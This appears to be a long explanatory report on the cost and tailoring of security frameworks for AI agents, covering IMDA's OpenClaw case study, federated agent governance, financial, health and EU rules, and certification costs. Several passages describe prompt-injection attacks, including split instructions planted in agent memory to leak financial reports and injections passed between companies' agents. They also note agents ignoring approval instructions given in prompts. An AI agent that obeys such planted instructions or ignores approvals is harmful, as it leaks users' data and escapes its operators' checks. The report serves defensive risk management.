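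The case study draws on the experience of GovTech, CSA and companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. Most of its advice concerns settings that the product leaves open or sets too generously:

| Setting | OpenClaw as supplied | What the organisation has to add |
|---|---|---|
| File access | Everything the person who installed it can open | A separate device or cloud machine, and an account with few rights |
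| Who can give instructions | Often anyone in a connected chat channel | Limits on who can post there, or approval before certain actions |
| Credentials | Stored where the agent can read them | Keys of its own, kept in a vault outside its reach |
| Network | No central check on outgoing requests | A proxy that decides which services it can contact, and how often |
| Approval | Instructions in the prompt, which the model may ignore | Approval steps that other software enforces |
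| Log | A temporary folder that the computer clears at each restart | A permanent folder |
| Add-ons ("skills") | A public marketplace with little vetting | Only add-ons with readable code or a known publisher |

The marketplace needs particular care. Koi Security found 341 malicious add-ons there on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February.

IMDA recommends giving the agent a placeholder instead of the real key. When the agent sends a request, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key from the vault. Because the agent never has the key, an injection can't make the agent reveal it. An injection can still make the agent misuse any service the proxy allows, so the list of permitted services matters as much as the vault.

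The organisation should also keep the stop switch, network rules and logging where the agent can't reach them. Other system settings can prevent the computer from enforcing even correct rules, so IMDA advises organisations to test the rules by asking the agent to do something it shouldn't be able to do. To test approvals, a tester can tell the agent to "clean up the folder" and check that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything.

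OpenClaw also remembers things between sessions, so an attacker can plant an attack in separate parts over time. In IMDA's example, one planted instruction tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares financial reports, and another tells it to copy any data gathered this way to an outside backup. Each looks harmless, but together they leak the data the next time somebody asks for a report. Restarting the agent doesn't help because the instructions stay in its memory. The organisation has to rebuild the agent from a clean copy, and may also have to restore its memory and connected services.

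IMDA advises against using OpenClaw in its open-source form for systems that handle sensitive data, which rules out that form for both the document agent and the refund agent. The advice is based on practitioners' experience, and the case study has no figures on how many incidents the added settings prevent. Still, an organisation that adopts OpenClaw without those settings is in effect letting someone else decide how its files and keys are handled. IMDA says that accepting such risks should be "an intentional decision".

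### When agents of several organisations meet

Reid and colleagues sort systems of connected agents by the rules that bind them. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can apply any security control itself. Under federated governance, several organisations connect their agents under agreed rules, and each controls only its own. In open environments, the agents have no common rules, so each organisation must treat the others as untrusted.

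An organisation can end up in an open environment without deciding to. The shop designed its refund agent for emails from people, but a customer may have her own assistant write the complaint. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may wrongly class such a system as entirely under their own control. The shop can't inspect the customer's assistant or make it follow any rules, and the assistant can keep rewording a rejected claim long after a person would give up. The limits in the payment system help here because they apply equally whoever wrote the email.

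A federated arrangement gives the shop more options. For example, if its parcel carrier offers an agent that confirms losses, the shop can connect its refund agent to that agent.

The shop first has to know that the messages come from the carrier's agent. Inside one company, a central system can issue every agent's identity. IMDA notes that current login systems are generally designed for a single, unique individual and don't work well for agents that act for several people or create further agents. Across companies, Reid and colleagues call for a shared identity system in which either side can check which organisation is responsible for an agent.

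Confirming an agent's identity doesn't establish what it may agree to. The carrier's agent might offer €30 in compensation for a €90 parcel, and the refund agent might accept, although nobody at the shop authorized it to settle claims. The carrier may then close the case, and the shop can't reopen it alone. Even if the shop once granted that authority and later withdrew it, the agent may accept an offer before the change reaches it. Reid and colleagues recommend human review of consequential commitments. The contract can also define what each agent may commit to and allow a period for cancelling.

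The two agents may also use the same word differently. To the carrier, "delivered" might mean that a driver left the parcel at a collection point, while the shop takes it to mean that the customer has the parcel. The companies have to agree on the definition, because even with a fixed message format, both agents can fill in the field correctly and still interpret it differently.

Errors can also spread through the connection. If an injection takes over the carrier's agent, its next message can carry the attack to the shop. The shop can filter or rephrase incoming messages and limit its agent's permissions. Tagging each piece of text with its origin would help both companies trace an attack to its source. Attackers do write text aimed at agents. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 injection attempts within 72 hours.

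Agreement between the two agents is also weaker confirmation than it seems. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of over 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both agents conclude that a parcel is lost, the shop should still look for a tracking record that no model wrote.

After a false refund, each company has only its own half of the record. The shop can see that the carrier's agent reported a loss, but not why. It would help to keep a joint log in which each company signs its own agent's entries. Signing prevents a company from later denying that an entry is its own, though it doesn't prove that the entry is true.

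The risk assessment has the same gap, because each company can test its own agent but needs the other's cooperation to test the two together. Reid and colleagues propose that the agreement require joint tests in a shared test environment, including attacks in which one agent is deliberately compromised. Unless the agreement specifies who organises and pays for these tests, they probably won't happen. In that case, the shop's assessment should record the combination as untested.

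The evidence for many of these failures comes from simulations and demonstrations, and organisations still rarely connect their agents to each other deliberately. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, for example, but the suppliers still use human negotiators. Reid and colleagues don't prescribe particular controls. A shop that only asks the carrier's agent for a parcel's status can reasonably start with a shared definition of "delivered" and a rule that the refund agent may not settle claims.

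### How finance scales its controls

Banks face the same problem on a larger scale. The Cyber Risk Institute's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to an international consultation, warns that overseeing institutions individually may not fully capture risks from agents that interact across them. The institute is a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations. Its Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF) still applies to each institution separately.

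The framework, released in February 2026, adapts NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework to finance. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* presents it as suitable for firms of varying size and complexity. It isn't mandatory, according to Taft's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. Like an overlay, it reduces the tailoring each firm has to do, but the controls it assigns depend on how far the whole firm has adopted AI.

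A firm starts with a questionnaire on six subjects: business impact, governance, deployment model, AI from third parties, organisational goals, and the sensitivity of its data. The answers place it in one of four stages, and the stage determines how many control objectives apply. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) gives the numbers for the first and last stages, and Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* gives all four:

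| Stage | Use of AI | Control objectives | Added since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Limited features | 21 | – |
| Minimal | Low-risk applications | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | High-risk applications in production | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | AI throughout the organisation | 230 | 37 |

American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* says the advantage is that banks are spared work on controls that don't yet apply to them. That is true at the Initial stage, which has 21 objectives. But the steepest increase comes at the next stage, where a bank with only low-risk applications already faces 126 objectives, or 55% of the full list. The Cyber Risk Institute itself argues that rules should scale with an institution's size so that compliance costs don't overwhelm small ones. A credit union considering its first AI application may find 126 objectives disproportionate.

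The stage also describes the whole firm rather than a single agent. In KPMG's summary, AI at the Minimal stage doesn't handle sensitive data. A small bank whose only AI is a document agent with access to salary tables would therefore probably count as Evolving, with 193 objectives. A large bank at the Embedded stage would have all 230 objectives, even when it adds a tool that only books meeting rooms. Both banks still need to assess the individual agent to decide how strictly to apply each objective.

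The framework also sets few specific values. For each objective, a reference guide gives five example controls and four examples of evidence, but KPMG, which contributed to the framework and sells related services, describes these as illustrative. One objective, Manage 3.1.5, covers monitoring suppliers' AI risks and their compliance with contracts, according to Taft. A bank has to address the subject, but it still has to decide how much notice suppliers must give of a new model.

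### Where the law fixes a value

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, goes further and requires a clinic to identify which staff need which categories of patient information and to make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. Tying the document agent's access to the employee asking was good advice in the running example, but a clinic whose agent searches patient files is legally required to have some such limit.

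If an outside company runs the agent and handles patient data for the clinic, HIPAA also requires the two to have a contract with certain terms. The supplier must report a breach of unsecured patient data without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering it. The clinic can negotiate a shorter deadline, such as 24 hours, but not a longer one.

The European Union's AI Act ties many duties to what an organisation uses a system for. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, decisions on promotion and dismissal, judging creditworthiness, and triage of emergency patients. The list does not include answering questions about the staff handbook or refunding lost parcels.

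A company can move from one category to the other without changing the agent's model, tools, files or users. If the personnel department asks the document agent to read the meeting notes and rank employees for redundancy, that is a high-risk use. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, so the ranking would still be high-risk even if a manager made the final decision. If the supplier sold the agent only for searching documents, the company has also changed the agent's intended purpose and takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the supplier. These include risk management and technical documentation.

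The company's duties as deployer determine several settings that it could previously choose. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell the affected employees about the ranking before it starts. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Without the ranking, it could have deleted the document agent's log sooner.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including the redundancy ranking and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts. Data protection and employment law apply to the ranking in the meantime.

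A company that reassesses its agent only when the model, tools, data sources, user group or prompt change would miss the redundancy ranking. It should therefore write down what the agent is for and reassess it whenever it is put to a new use.

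## What tailoring costs and how cost affects adoption

Reassessing an agent each time somebody puts it to a new use is sensible, but it takes time, and so does everything else a framework asks for. The cost has six parts:

| Cost | Example for the refund agent | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the framework | Reading the guidance and working out which parts apply | Once |
| Assessing the agent | Scoring risks, tracing how an email can lead to a payment, choosing limits | Once per agent |
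| Building and running controls | Programming the payment checks, reading the log every morning | At the start, then every day |
| Gathering evidence | Writing down the reasons for each choice, keeping test results | At the start, then before each audit |
| Repeating the work | Testing again after the supplier changes the model | After each relevant change |
| Lost speed or function | A €120 refund waits until Monday; the agent can't open a linked photo | Every day |

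Only part of this work is tailoring, such as deciding whether employees should approve refunds above €50 or above €20. The shop would have to build and run the payment checks even if a framework came with every value filled in. With the settings chosen earlier, a 15-minute log review every morning takes 91 hours a year, and one two-minute approval a day takes another 12. If the owner complains that the framework is too expensive, she may mean these 103 hours, which clearer guidance wouldn't remove.

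Tailoring can also save money. If an employee had to confirm all 29 daily refunds of up to €200, the confirmations would take about 350 hours a year instead of 12. Choosing the €50 limit takes an afternoon and saves at least that much time within a week.

### One agent or fifty

The hours in the next two calculations are invented. Suppose an organisation needs 400 hours to learn a framework, fit it to its own rules and prepare the forms, and then 40 hours to assess each agent. For *n* agents, the average cost per agent in hours is

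400/n + 40

| Agents | Total hours | Hours per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440 |
| 5 | 600 | 120 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 67 |
| 50 | 2,400 | 48 |

The web shop has only one agent, so it can't spread the cost of set-up. A company with fifty agents spends about a ninth as much on each, even if its staff work no faster. Later changes are a bigger burden for the large company. If each of its fifty agents changes twice a year and each change takes ten hours to reassess, reassessment takes 1,000 hours a year, more than half of a full-time job.

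Organisations can share some of this work through an overlay. Suppose an overlay takes 2,000 hours to write and cuts the local work on each deployment from 200 hours to 60. Each use saves 140 hours, so the total saving exceeds the writing time from the fifteenth deployment. If the overlay fits badly and saves only 70 hours each time, this takes until the 29th.

No shop with one agent would write this overlay, because it would spend 2,000 hours to save 140. Each shop does best by waiting for someone else to write it. A public body, a trade association or a supplier with many customers is better placed to do so. Whoever writes the overlay also has to keep it current. If that takes 500 hours a year, at least four new deployments must use the overlay each year to justify the upkeep.

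### Kaplow on rules and standards

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) analyses the same trade-off for laws. A rule, such as a fixed speed limit, settles in advance what people may do, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves this open until somebody applies it. A good rule takes more effort to write, but under a standard every driver has to work out what speed is reasonable, and every court has to decide this again. Writing a detailed rule is therefore worth the effort when many similar cases will arise. When cases are rare or differ widely, it takes less effort to decide each one as it comes up.

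"Audit regularly" is a standard in this sense. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners needed little time to write it, but if a thousand organisations each spend two hours choosing a frequency, that adds up to 2,000 hours. A single frequency for everyone would save those hours but be wrong for many organisations, since the document agent needs a weekly review and the refund agent a daily one. A rule with two cases would work better, requiring daily audits if the agent can pay out money and weekly audits if it can only read. Someone would have to work out which cases to distinguish, but they would only have to do it once.

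Kaplow also points out that people may not bother to find out what a law requires if doing so is expensive. They are then more likely to follow a precise rule than a vague standard, even if the standard would be better in principle. This applies especially to small organisations, which can rarely pay someone to interpret a term like "low-risk".

His analysis fits voluntary frameworks imperfectly. When a law is vague, a court eventually decides what it means in a disputed case. But if a shop using a voluntary framework never chooses a review frequency, there may be no court or auditor to choose one later. A vague framework can therefore leave the shop less protected without adding any expense to its budget.

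### What certification costs

Official cost figures exist for older security schemes, though they mostly measure the cost of proving that controls are in place. The most detailed are for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires US defence suppliers to show that they protect government information. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) estimates costs for each of the program's three levels. Level 1 covers basic contract information, and firms assess themselves every year. Level 2 covers more sensitive information, and firms either assess themselves or hire an accredited assessor every three years, depending on the contract. Level 3 adds controls for a small group of suppliers, whom government staff assess.

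The table gives the estimates over three years. For Level 1 and for maintenance, it multiplies the annual figure by three.

| | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | $17,931 | $12,126 |
| Level 2, self-assessment | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2, certification | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3, certification, on top of Level 2 | $12,802 | $44,445 |
| Level 3, building the extra controls | $2,700,000 | $21,100,000 |
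| Level 3, maintaining them | $1,470,000 | $12,360,000 |

The Level 1 and Level 2 figures exclude the cost of the controls themselves, because earlier rules already required them. The Department includes the controls at Level 3, where a small firm spends more than $4 million on them. Assessments, including the Level 2 certification the firm needs first, make up less than 3% of its total cost. Level 3 controls are unusually demanding, so assessments would be a larger share of the cost for a simple agent, but a figure for "compliance" is of little use unless readers know whether it includes the controls.

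Proving compliance to outsiders is also expensive. The security requirements at Level 2 are the same with or without an outside assessor, but certification costs a small firm almost three times as much as self-assessment. The initial certification costs $101,752 and takes about 430 hours. About 45% of the cost goes to an outside IT provider who helps the firm prepare, and 31% goes to the assessors. At Level 1, the Department even estimates higher costs for small firms than for larger ones, because it assumes that small firms hire a provider at $260 an hour while larger firms use their own IT staff at $97.

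In its replies to comments on the rule, the Department of Defense (2024) says that these figures are averages for rulemaking and that supply and demand will set assessors' prices. It also assumes that firms pass at the first attempt, and several commenters thought it had underestimated the costs. CMMC covers every system a firm uses to handle the protected information and leaves firms little to tailor. The shop therefore can't use this table to estimate the cost of assessing its refund agent. The table's general pattern is more likely to apply, which is that outside assessment multiplies the cost and firms without specialists pay more for the same work.

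The figures for federal cloud services are less reliable. Under FedRAMP, a US agency can sponsor a cloud service's security authorisation, which other agencies can then use. For *Cloud Security*, GAO, Congress's audit office, asked six agencies what sponsorship had cost them from 2020 to 2022. Five gave estimates, covering 59 authorisations in total. Most estimates were between $69,000 and $400,000, but the lowest was about $12,000 and the highest $706,000. Two of the five had no figures for another 23 authorisations, and the sixth agency hadn't tracked its costs.

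Cost estimates from agencies and cloud providers ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. They varied partly because the White House budget office hadn't told agencies which costs to track, so agencies and providers counted different things. A company that wants to know what its own framework costs should therefore record the hours spent on assessment, controls and evidence separately, starting with its first agent, because it can't reconstruct them later.

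FedRAMP also shows the benefit of sharing security assessments. By April 2023 it had authorised 300 services, and the 24 largest agencies had used those authorisations 1,478 times, or about five times per service. In most cases, the agency didn't have to sponsor the assessment itself. The same approach could work for agents bought from a supplier, if the supplier paid for one thorough assessment and each customer checked only its own settings.

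### Does cost keep organisations away?

A GAO official told Federal News Network that uncertainty about FedRAMP's costs would "probably" scare people away. That is plausible, but it was his opinion rather than a finding. If cost were the main obstacle to adoption, cheap schemes should reach most of the organisations they are meant for.

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is a useful test of how cost affects adoption. It certifies five basic technical controls, and organisations renew the certificate every year. According to DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, an earlier evaluation found that people largely considered the scheme affordable, easy to attain and cost-effective. But the technology news site DIGIT reports that only 14% of British businesses knew of it, though awareness was higher among medium-sized businesses (50%) and large ones (59%).

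The earlier evaluation, DSIT's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation*, which the consultancy Pye Tait carried out for the government, included 74 organisations that had never taken part. DIGIT reports that 64% of them hadn't heard of the scheme before the survey, so its price can't have been what kept them out. Only about 27 had heard of it, too few to measure how often cost was the reason for staying out. The views of organisations that already hold a certificate are also a poor guide to the effect of price, because that group excludes those that found certification too expensive.

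Being small doesn't by itself keep firms out of Cyber Essentials either. The scheme issued 37,298 basic certificates in the year to March 2025. The *Cyber Essentials brochure*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports that about 70% of them went to micro and small organisations. That is still below their share of British businesses, almost all of which are micro or small.

The same lack of awareness probably exists for guidance on agents. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, Chris Harris of the security company DTEX says private companies often don't know that government resources exist. This is his impression, and his company sells in this market. The guidance on agents is also much newer than Cyber Essentials, so there is little reason to expect more companies to know about it.

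Another possible cause is that nobody requires the work. American defence suppliers have had to implement Level 2's security requirements since the end of 2017, but nobody checked before awarding a contract. In 2019, the Department of Defense's inspector general found that contractors weren't implementing them consistently. Some commenters on the CMMC rule said that companies had put off the work until they knew which level would apply to them. Suppliers could delay, perhaps to save money, only because no contract depended on proof. The Department of Defense (2025) set 10 November 2025 as the date the CMMC requirement takes effect in contracts, which gives suppliers who want that work a strong reason to pay.

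A legal requirement is weak without checks, even when it applies to government agencies. At the start of the 2023 fiscal year, nine federal agencies reported using cloud services that FedRAMP hadn't authorised, although they were required to use authorised ones. Officials at two agencies said some of these services met specific needs or predated the programme. GAO partly blamed poor monitoring.

For most agents, there is no duty and no customer asks for proof. Someone who buys a phone case doesn't ask whether the shop's refund agent follows IMDA's framework. A large retailer that sells the shop's cases might ask, and it could make an assessment a condition of the contract. The shop could then compare the cost with the value of the contract.

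Lack of skills is harder to separate from cost. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on small and medium-sized companies, cites a 2025 survey by the German digital industry association Bitkom in which companies named legal uncertainty, missing technical knowledge and a lack of staff among the main barriers to using AI. A company that can hire a consultant pays for the knowledge it lacks, as the small suppliers do in the CMMC estimates. But a larger budget won't help a company that can't find a consultant who understands agents.

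Koch and Wellbrock also collect figures on firm size and on agents, most of which say little about security frameworks:

| Who asked | Result | What it says about agent frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Bitkom, an industry association | 36% of German companies used AI in 2025 | Little, since it concerns any use of AI |
| KfW, a state development bank | 20% of small and medium-sized German firms used AI in 2022–2024, and 36% of those with more than 50 employees | Smaller firms have less experience to build on |
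| Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body | 68% of organisations can't clearly tell people's activity from agents' | Many would fail a basic requirement of most frameworks |

Koch and Wellbrock don't give the sample sizes, so it is hard to judge how precise these percentages are. Two other figures have the same problem. IT Brew, also citing the Cloud Security Alliance, reports that 65% of enterprises had had at least one incident involving an agent. Satta Chiris and Mishra cite a finding that fewer than 10% of organisations have robust governance frameworks for AI. Both figures suggest that many organisations lack controls, but they don't show why. Finding out whether cost is the reason would require surveying organisations that know an agent framework and have decided against it.

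The last rival explanation is that the benefit is unclear. The British government can at least cite insurance data for Cyber Essentials. *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* says that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, though some of that difference may exist because careful organisations are more likely to get certified. Agent frameworks don't have even this kind of evidence yet, since they have mostly been tested on worked examples.

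The shop can still compare the cost with the likely benefit. At €40 an hour, the invented 440 hours cost €17,600. With the payment limits and alerts in place, a fraudster who spaces out his emails can take at most €600 before somebody looks at the alert. The remaining work would have to prevent about 30 such frauds to pay for itself, leaving aside what it does for customers' data. The owner could reasonably set the limits and skip most of the framework. In this case, cost and unclear benefit are the same reason for skipping it, because €17,600 is too much only relative to the benefit.

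The older schemes suggest that the first barriers to adoption are not knowing about a framework and not being asked to prove that it is followed. Cost matters only once an organisation knows the framework and has a reason to use it, and it then influences how thoroughly the organisation does the work more than whether it adopts the framework.

### Agents that assessors can't characterise

Some projects stop because companies cannot verify an agent's output, a problem that a bigger budget may not fix. Koch and Wellbrock cite research by Apostolou and colleagues, who report that companies may build advanced agents as experiments but never put them into production for this reason. In many settings, human review is the only check they trust.

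Reid and colleagues give a technical reason. Agents can fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, react to small changes in wording and misstate their confidence. These faults are hard to characterise scientifically, and researchers often disagree on how to measure their frequency. Agents do best in programming, where software can check the result and errors surface quickly. A lawyer has to check a legal opinion, and a long-term plan may have no correct answer to compare it with.

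An assessor can describe the refund agent fairly completely because it has three tools and the payment system limits how much it can lose. If the shop instead wants a general assistant that browses the web, runs code and picks its own tools, the assessor can't list everything it might do, so every likelihood score is a guess. Another month of testing would produce more results but wouldn't establish a limit on the possible loss. The project stalls because the assessor can't justify approving the assistant and has no specific fault to report.

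This explanation is convincing for open-ended agents, though the evidence for it is thin. A company may also say that a project has stalled over security when the agent wasn't useful enough. And an assessor doesn't always have to predict what an agent will do. If the assistant runs in an isolated environment with copies of the files and no way to send anything, the harm it can do is limited however it behaves, so the assessor can approve that version.

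Khoo and colleagues also argue that customised assessment of every agent is unsustainable in the long run, though they accept it as an interim measure. This is a judgement, since they report no measurements of the time it takes. The arithmetic supports it for large organisations. If a fully customised assessment takes 200 hours, fifty agents need 10,000 hours, or about six people working for a year. The web shop has one agent and could manage 200 hours, so it could probably continue with customised assessment.

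### Refusing, adopting on paper and narrowing

An organisation that finds a framework too expensive may run the agent without it or decide not to use the agent at all. A survey would count both as non-adoption, although running the agent without the framework leaves customers exposed to security risks, while in the other case the organisation only loses the agent's benefits.

It can also adopt the framework only on paper, by appointing an owner, copying the controls into a document and marking them as implemented, while nobody reads the log. The contractors in the inspector general's audit had accepted the security requirements in their contracts but didn't implement them consistently. Paper adoption is worse than open refusal in one respect, because customers and managers rely on controls that don't work. It also takes little effort, so pressure to adopt the framework will tend to produce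 more of it if nobody checks the controls.

Narrowing what the agent can do is more honest. Koch and Wellbrock describe three patterns for small companies. A read-first agent can search, compare and draft but can't write to other systems. A prepare-and-approve agent prepares an action for a person to confirm. A standard-case agent handles narrowly defined cases alone and hands off everything else. The document agent already follows the first pattern. The refund agent follows the third, though they advise against starting with autonomous high-value payments.

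The shop could narrow its agent to the second pattern and have an employee confirm every refund. Suppose this cuts the assessment from 440 hours to 100, because an injection can no longer cause a payment on its own. The shop saves those 340 hours only once, while the additional confirmations take about 340 hours every year. Narrowing the agent is therefore a good way to start, but it takes more staff time overall if it continues past the first year. Narrowing the document agent causes much less inconvenience, because the company can leave out the personnel folders and affect only the few people who need them.

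Narrowing an agent's tasks can also go too far. If the agent only sorts emails into folders, the shop avoids most of the risk but loses most of the benefit it bought the agent for. Employees may then turn to a general chatbot that nobody has assessed.

Koch and Wellbrock's minimum set for a small company has 14 items, including an agent register, named owners, a permission model, an audit trail and a kill switch. They also suggest a one-page charter that states the agent's purpose, users, data, permitted and forbidden actions, owner and shutdown procedure. The shop could write the charter in a morning. A page that someone keeps up to date is more useful than 200 copied controls, though Koch and Wellbrock haven't tested their set in the field.

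### Ways to reduce the cost

Which remedy helps most depends on how many agents an organisation has. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time in the invented example, where the set-up takes 400 hours and each agent takes 40.

| | One agent | Fifty agents |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 440 hours | 2,400 hours |
| Questionnaires cut each assessment to 15 hours | 415 hours | 1,150 hours |
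| An overlay or secure defaults cut the set-up to 100 hours | 140 hours | 2,100 hours |

Large organisations therefore gain most from faster assessments, while small ones gain most from work that others have done for them. A small company saves almost nothing by copying a bank's questionnaire.

Staged requirements spread the hours out without reducing them. The Department of Defense chose a three-year rollout partly to limit the financial impact on small firms, according to *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements* (Friedman, 2025). Suppliers can also leave some requirements open for up to 180 days if they have a plan for meeting them. But staging can lead an organisation to postpone the control it needs first. Fraudsters can attack before the second stage, so the shop should set the payment limits before the agent pays its first refund. It can leave the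 finer definitions of unusual activity until later.

The Department refused to relax its requirements for small firms, arguing that information is no less valuable when a smaller company holds it. For agents, it also makes more sense to base the stages on what the agent can do than on the number of employees. The banking framework's stages describe the whole firm rather than what an agent can do.

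Khoo and colleagues recommend questionnaires for large organisations. Developers declare an agent's capabilities, risks and controls on a simple form, and a central team validates and audits the answers. The form saves time because most developers don't have to study the framework, but it fails if a developer misunderstands a question. For example, someone might tick "no outside content" for the refund agent because the mailbox belongs to the shop, and the form would then omit the controls against injection. The central team can look for such mistakes by fully assessing a few agents. Doing this for five of the fifty adds 125 hours to the 1,150, for a total of 1,275, still far below 2,400.

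AURA stores earlier actions with their scores and safeguards, and skips a new evaluation if it finds an exact or close match. This saves effort when an organisation has many similar agents. But two similar actions can differ in an important detail, such as whether a refund goes to the original card or to a new account. AURA also reuses any wrong score in its memory for every action that matches it. An organisation should allow this shortcut only for actions it can easily reverse.

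Secure defaults move the work to the supplier. If a shop buys a refund agent that comes with a €20 limit, refunds only to the original card, and logging switched on, the shop is protected before anyone there has read a framework. In Kaplow's terms, the supplier writes the rule once for all its customers. The limit will be wrong for some of them. A shop that sells pianos, for example, would soon need to raise it. The greater risk is that a supplier chooses generous defaults to make its product look more capable, and that customers assume somebody has checked them. The supplier should therefore state what kind of shop it designed the defaults for.

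Simpler guidance can help with the choices that remain. NCSC's *Motivating small organisations take action* describes a private trial of a security toolkit that breaks the work into clear actions and rewards users for completing them. NCSC reports a "meaningful increase" in voluntary participation and says most participants carried out the measures correctly. Trial participants may be keener than other small organisations, and completing the actions may not reduce incidents. Even so, like the evidence on awareness, the result suggests that some organisations will do the work if told exactly what to do.

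Shared overlays save the most once enough organisations use them, but every adopter also inherits their mistakes. If an overlay for refund agents doesn't limit the number of payments, every shop that relies on it has the same gap, and a fraudster who finds it in one shop can try the rest. A shop that had done its own assessment might have made a different mistake, but finding that one wouldn't help the fraudster elsewhere. However, more people read a shared overlay, so somebody is more likely to notice the gap. The author needs a way to tell all adopters about a correction, and each adopter has to record which version it used.

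The newest remedy is to let a language model write the first draft. NIST's *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (2026) explains how to do this with the Cybersecurity Framework. MeriTalk reports that NIST released the draft guide on 19 August and took comments until 15 October. The guide gives three examples that use the documents of a fictional bank. In the first, the model checks whether the bank's policies agree with its strategy. In the second, it uses policies, audit findings and interview notes to describe the bank's current security. In the third, it drafts a description of the security the bank should aim for.

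NIST lists "compressing the initial drafting from weeks to hours" as one benefit of drafting with AI. This is an example, not a measurement, and it covers only the first draft. Qualified people still have to review the result, and NIST warns that the model can produce plausible but false statements. NIST also suggests comparing the output of several tools and checking how each one stores data before uploading anything confidential. The storage check matters because a security plan would help an attacker.

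The sample prompts contain some good precautions. They instruct the model to use only the attached documents, cite them, and state plainly when the documents don't cover an outcome. The model must also list where its description relies on a written procedure that nobody has observed in practice. An organisation can copy these instructions even if it uses another framework.

The draft can still be incomplete, like the rules that models extracted in Kholkar and Ahuja's test, and a reviewer may not notice what is missing from a fluent text. It would help to have one person list the five worst things the agent could do, and only then read the draft and look for each of them.

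Using a model to draft the documents also makes it easier to adopt a framework only on paper. An organisation with a good policy handbook but poor security practices can now produce a complete, consistent and well-cited description of controls that nobody operates. An auditor who receives such a document should ask for evidence that the controls are in use, such as the record of a specific recent log review.
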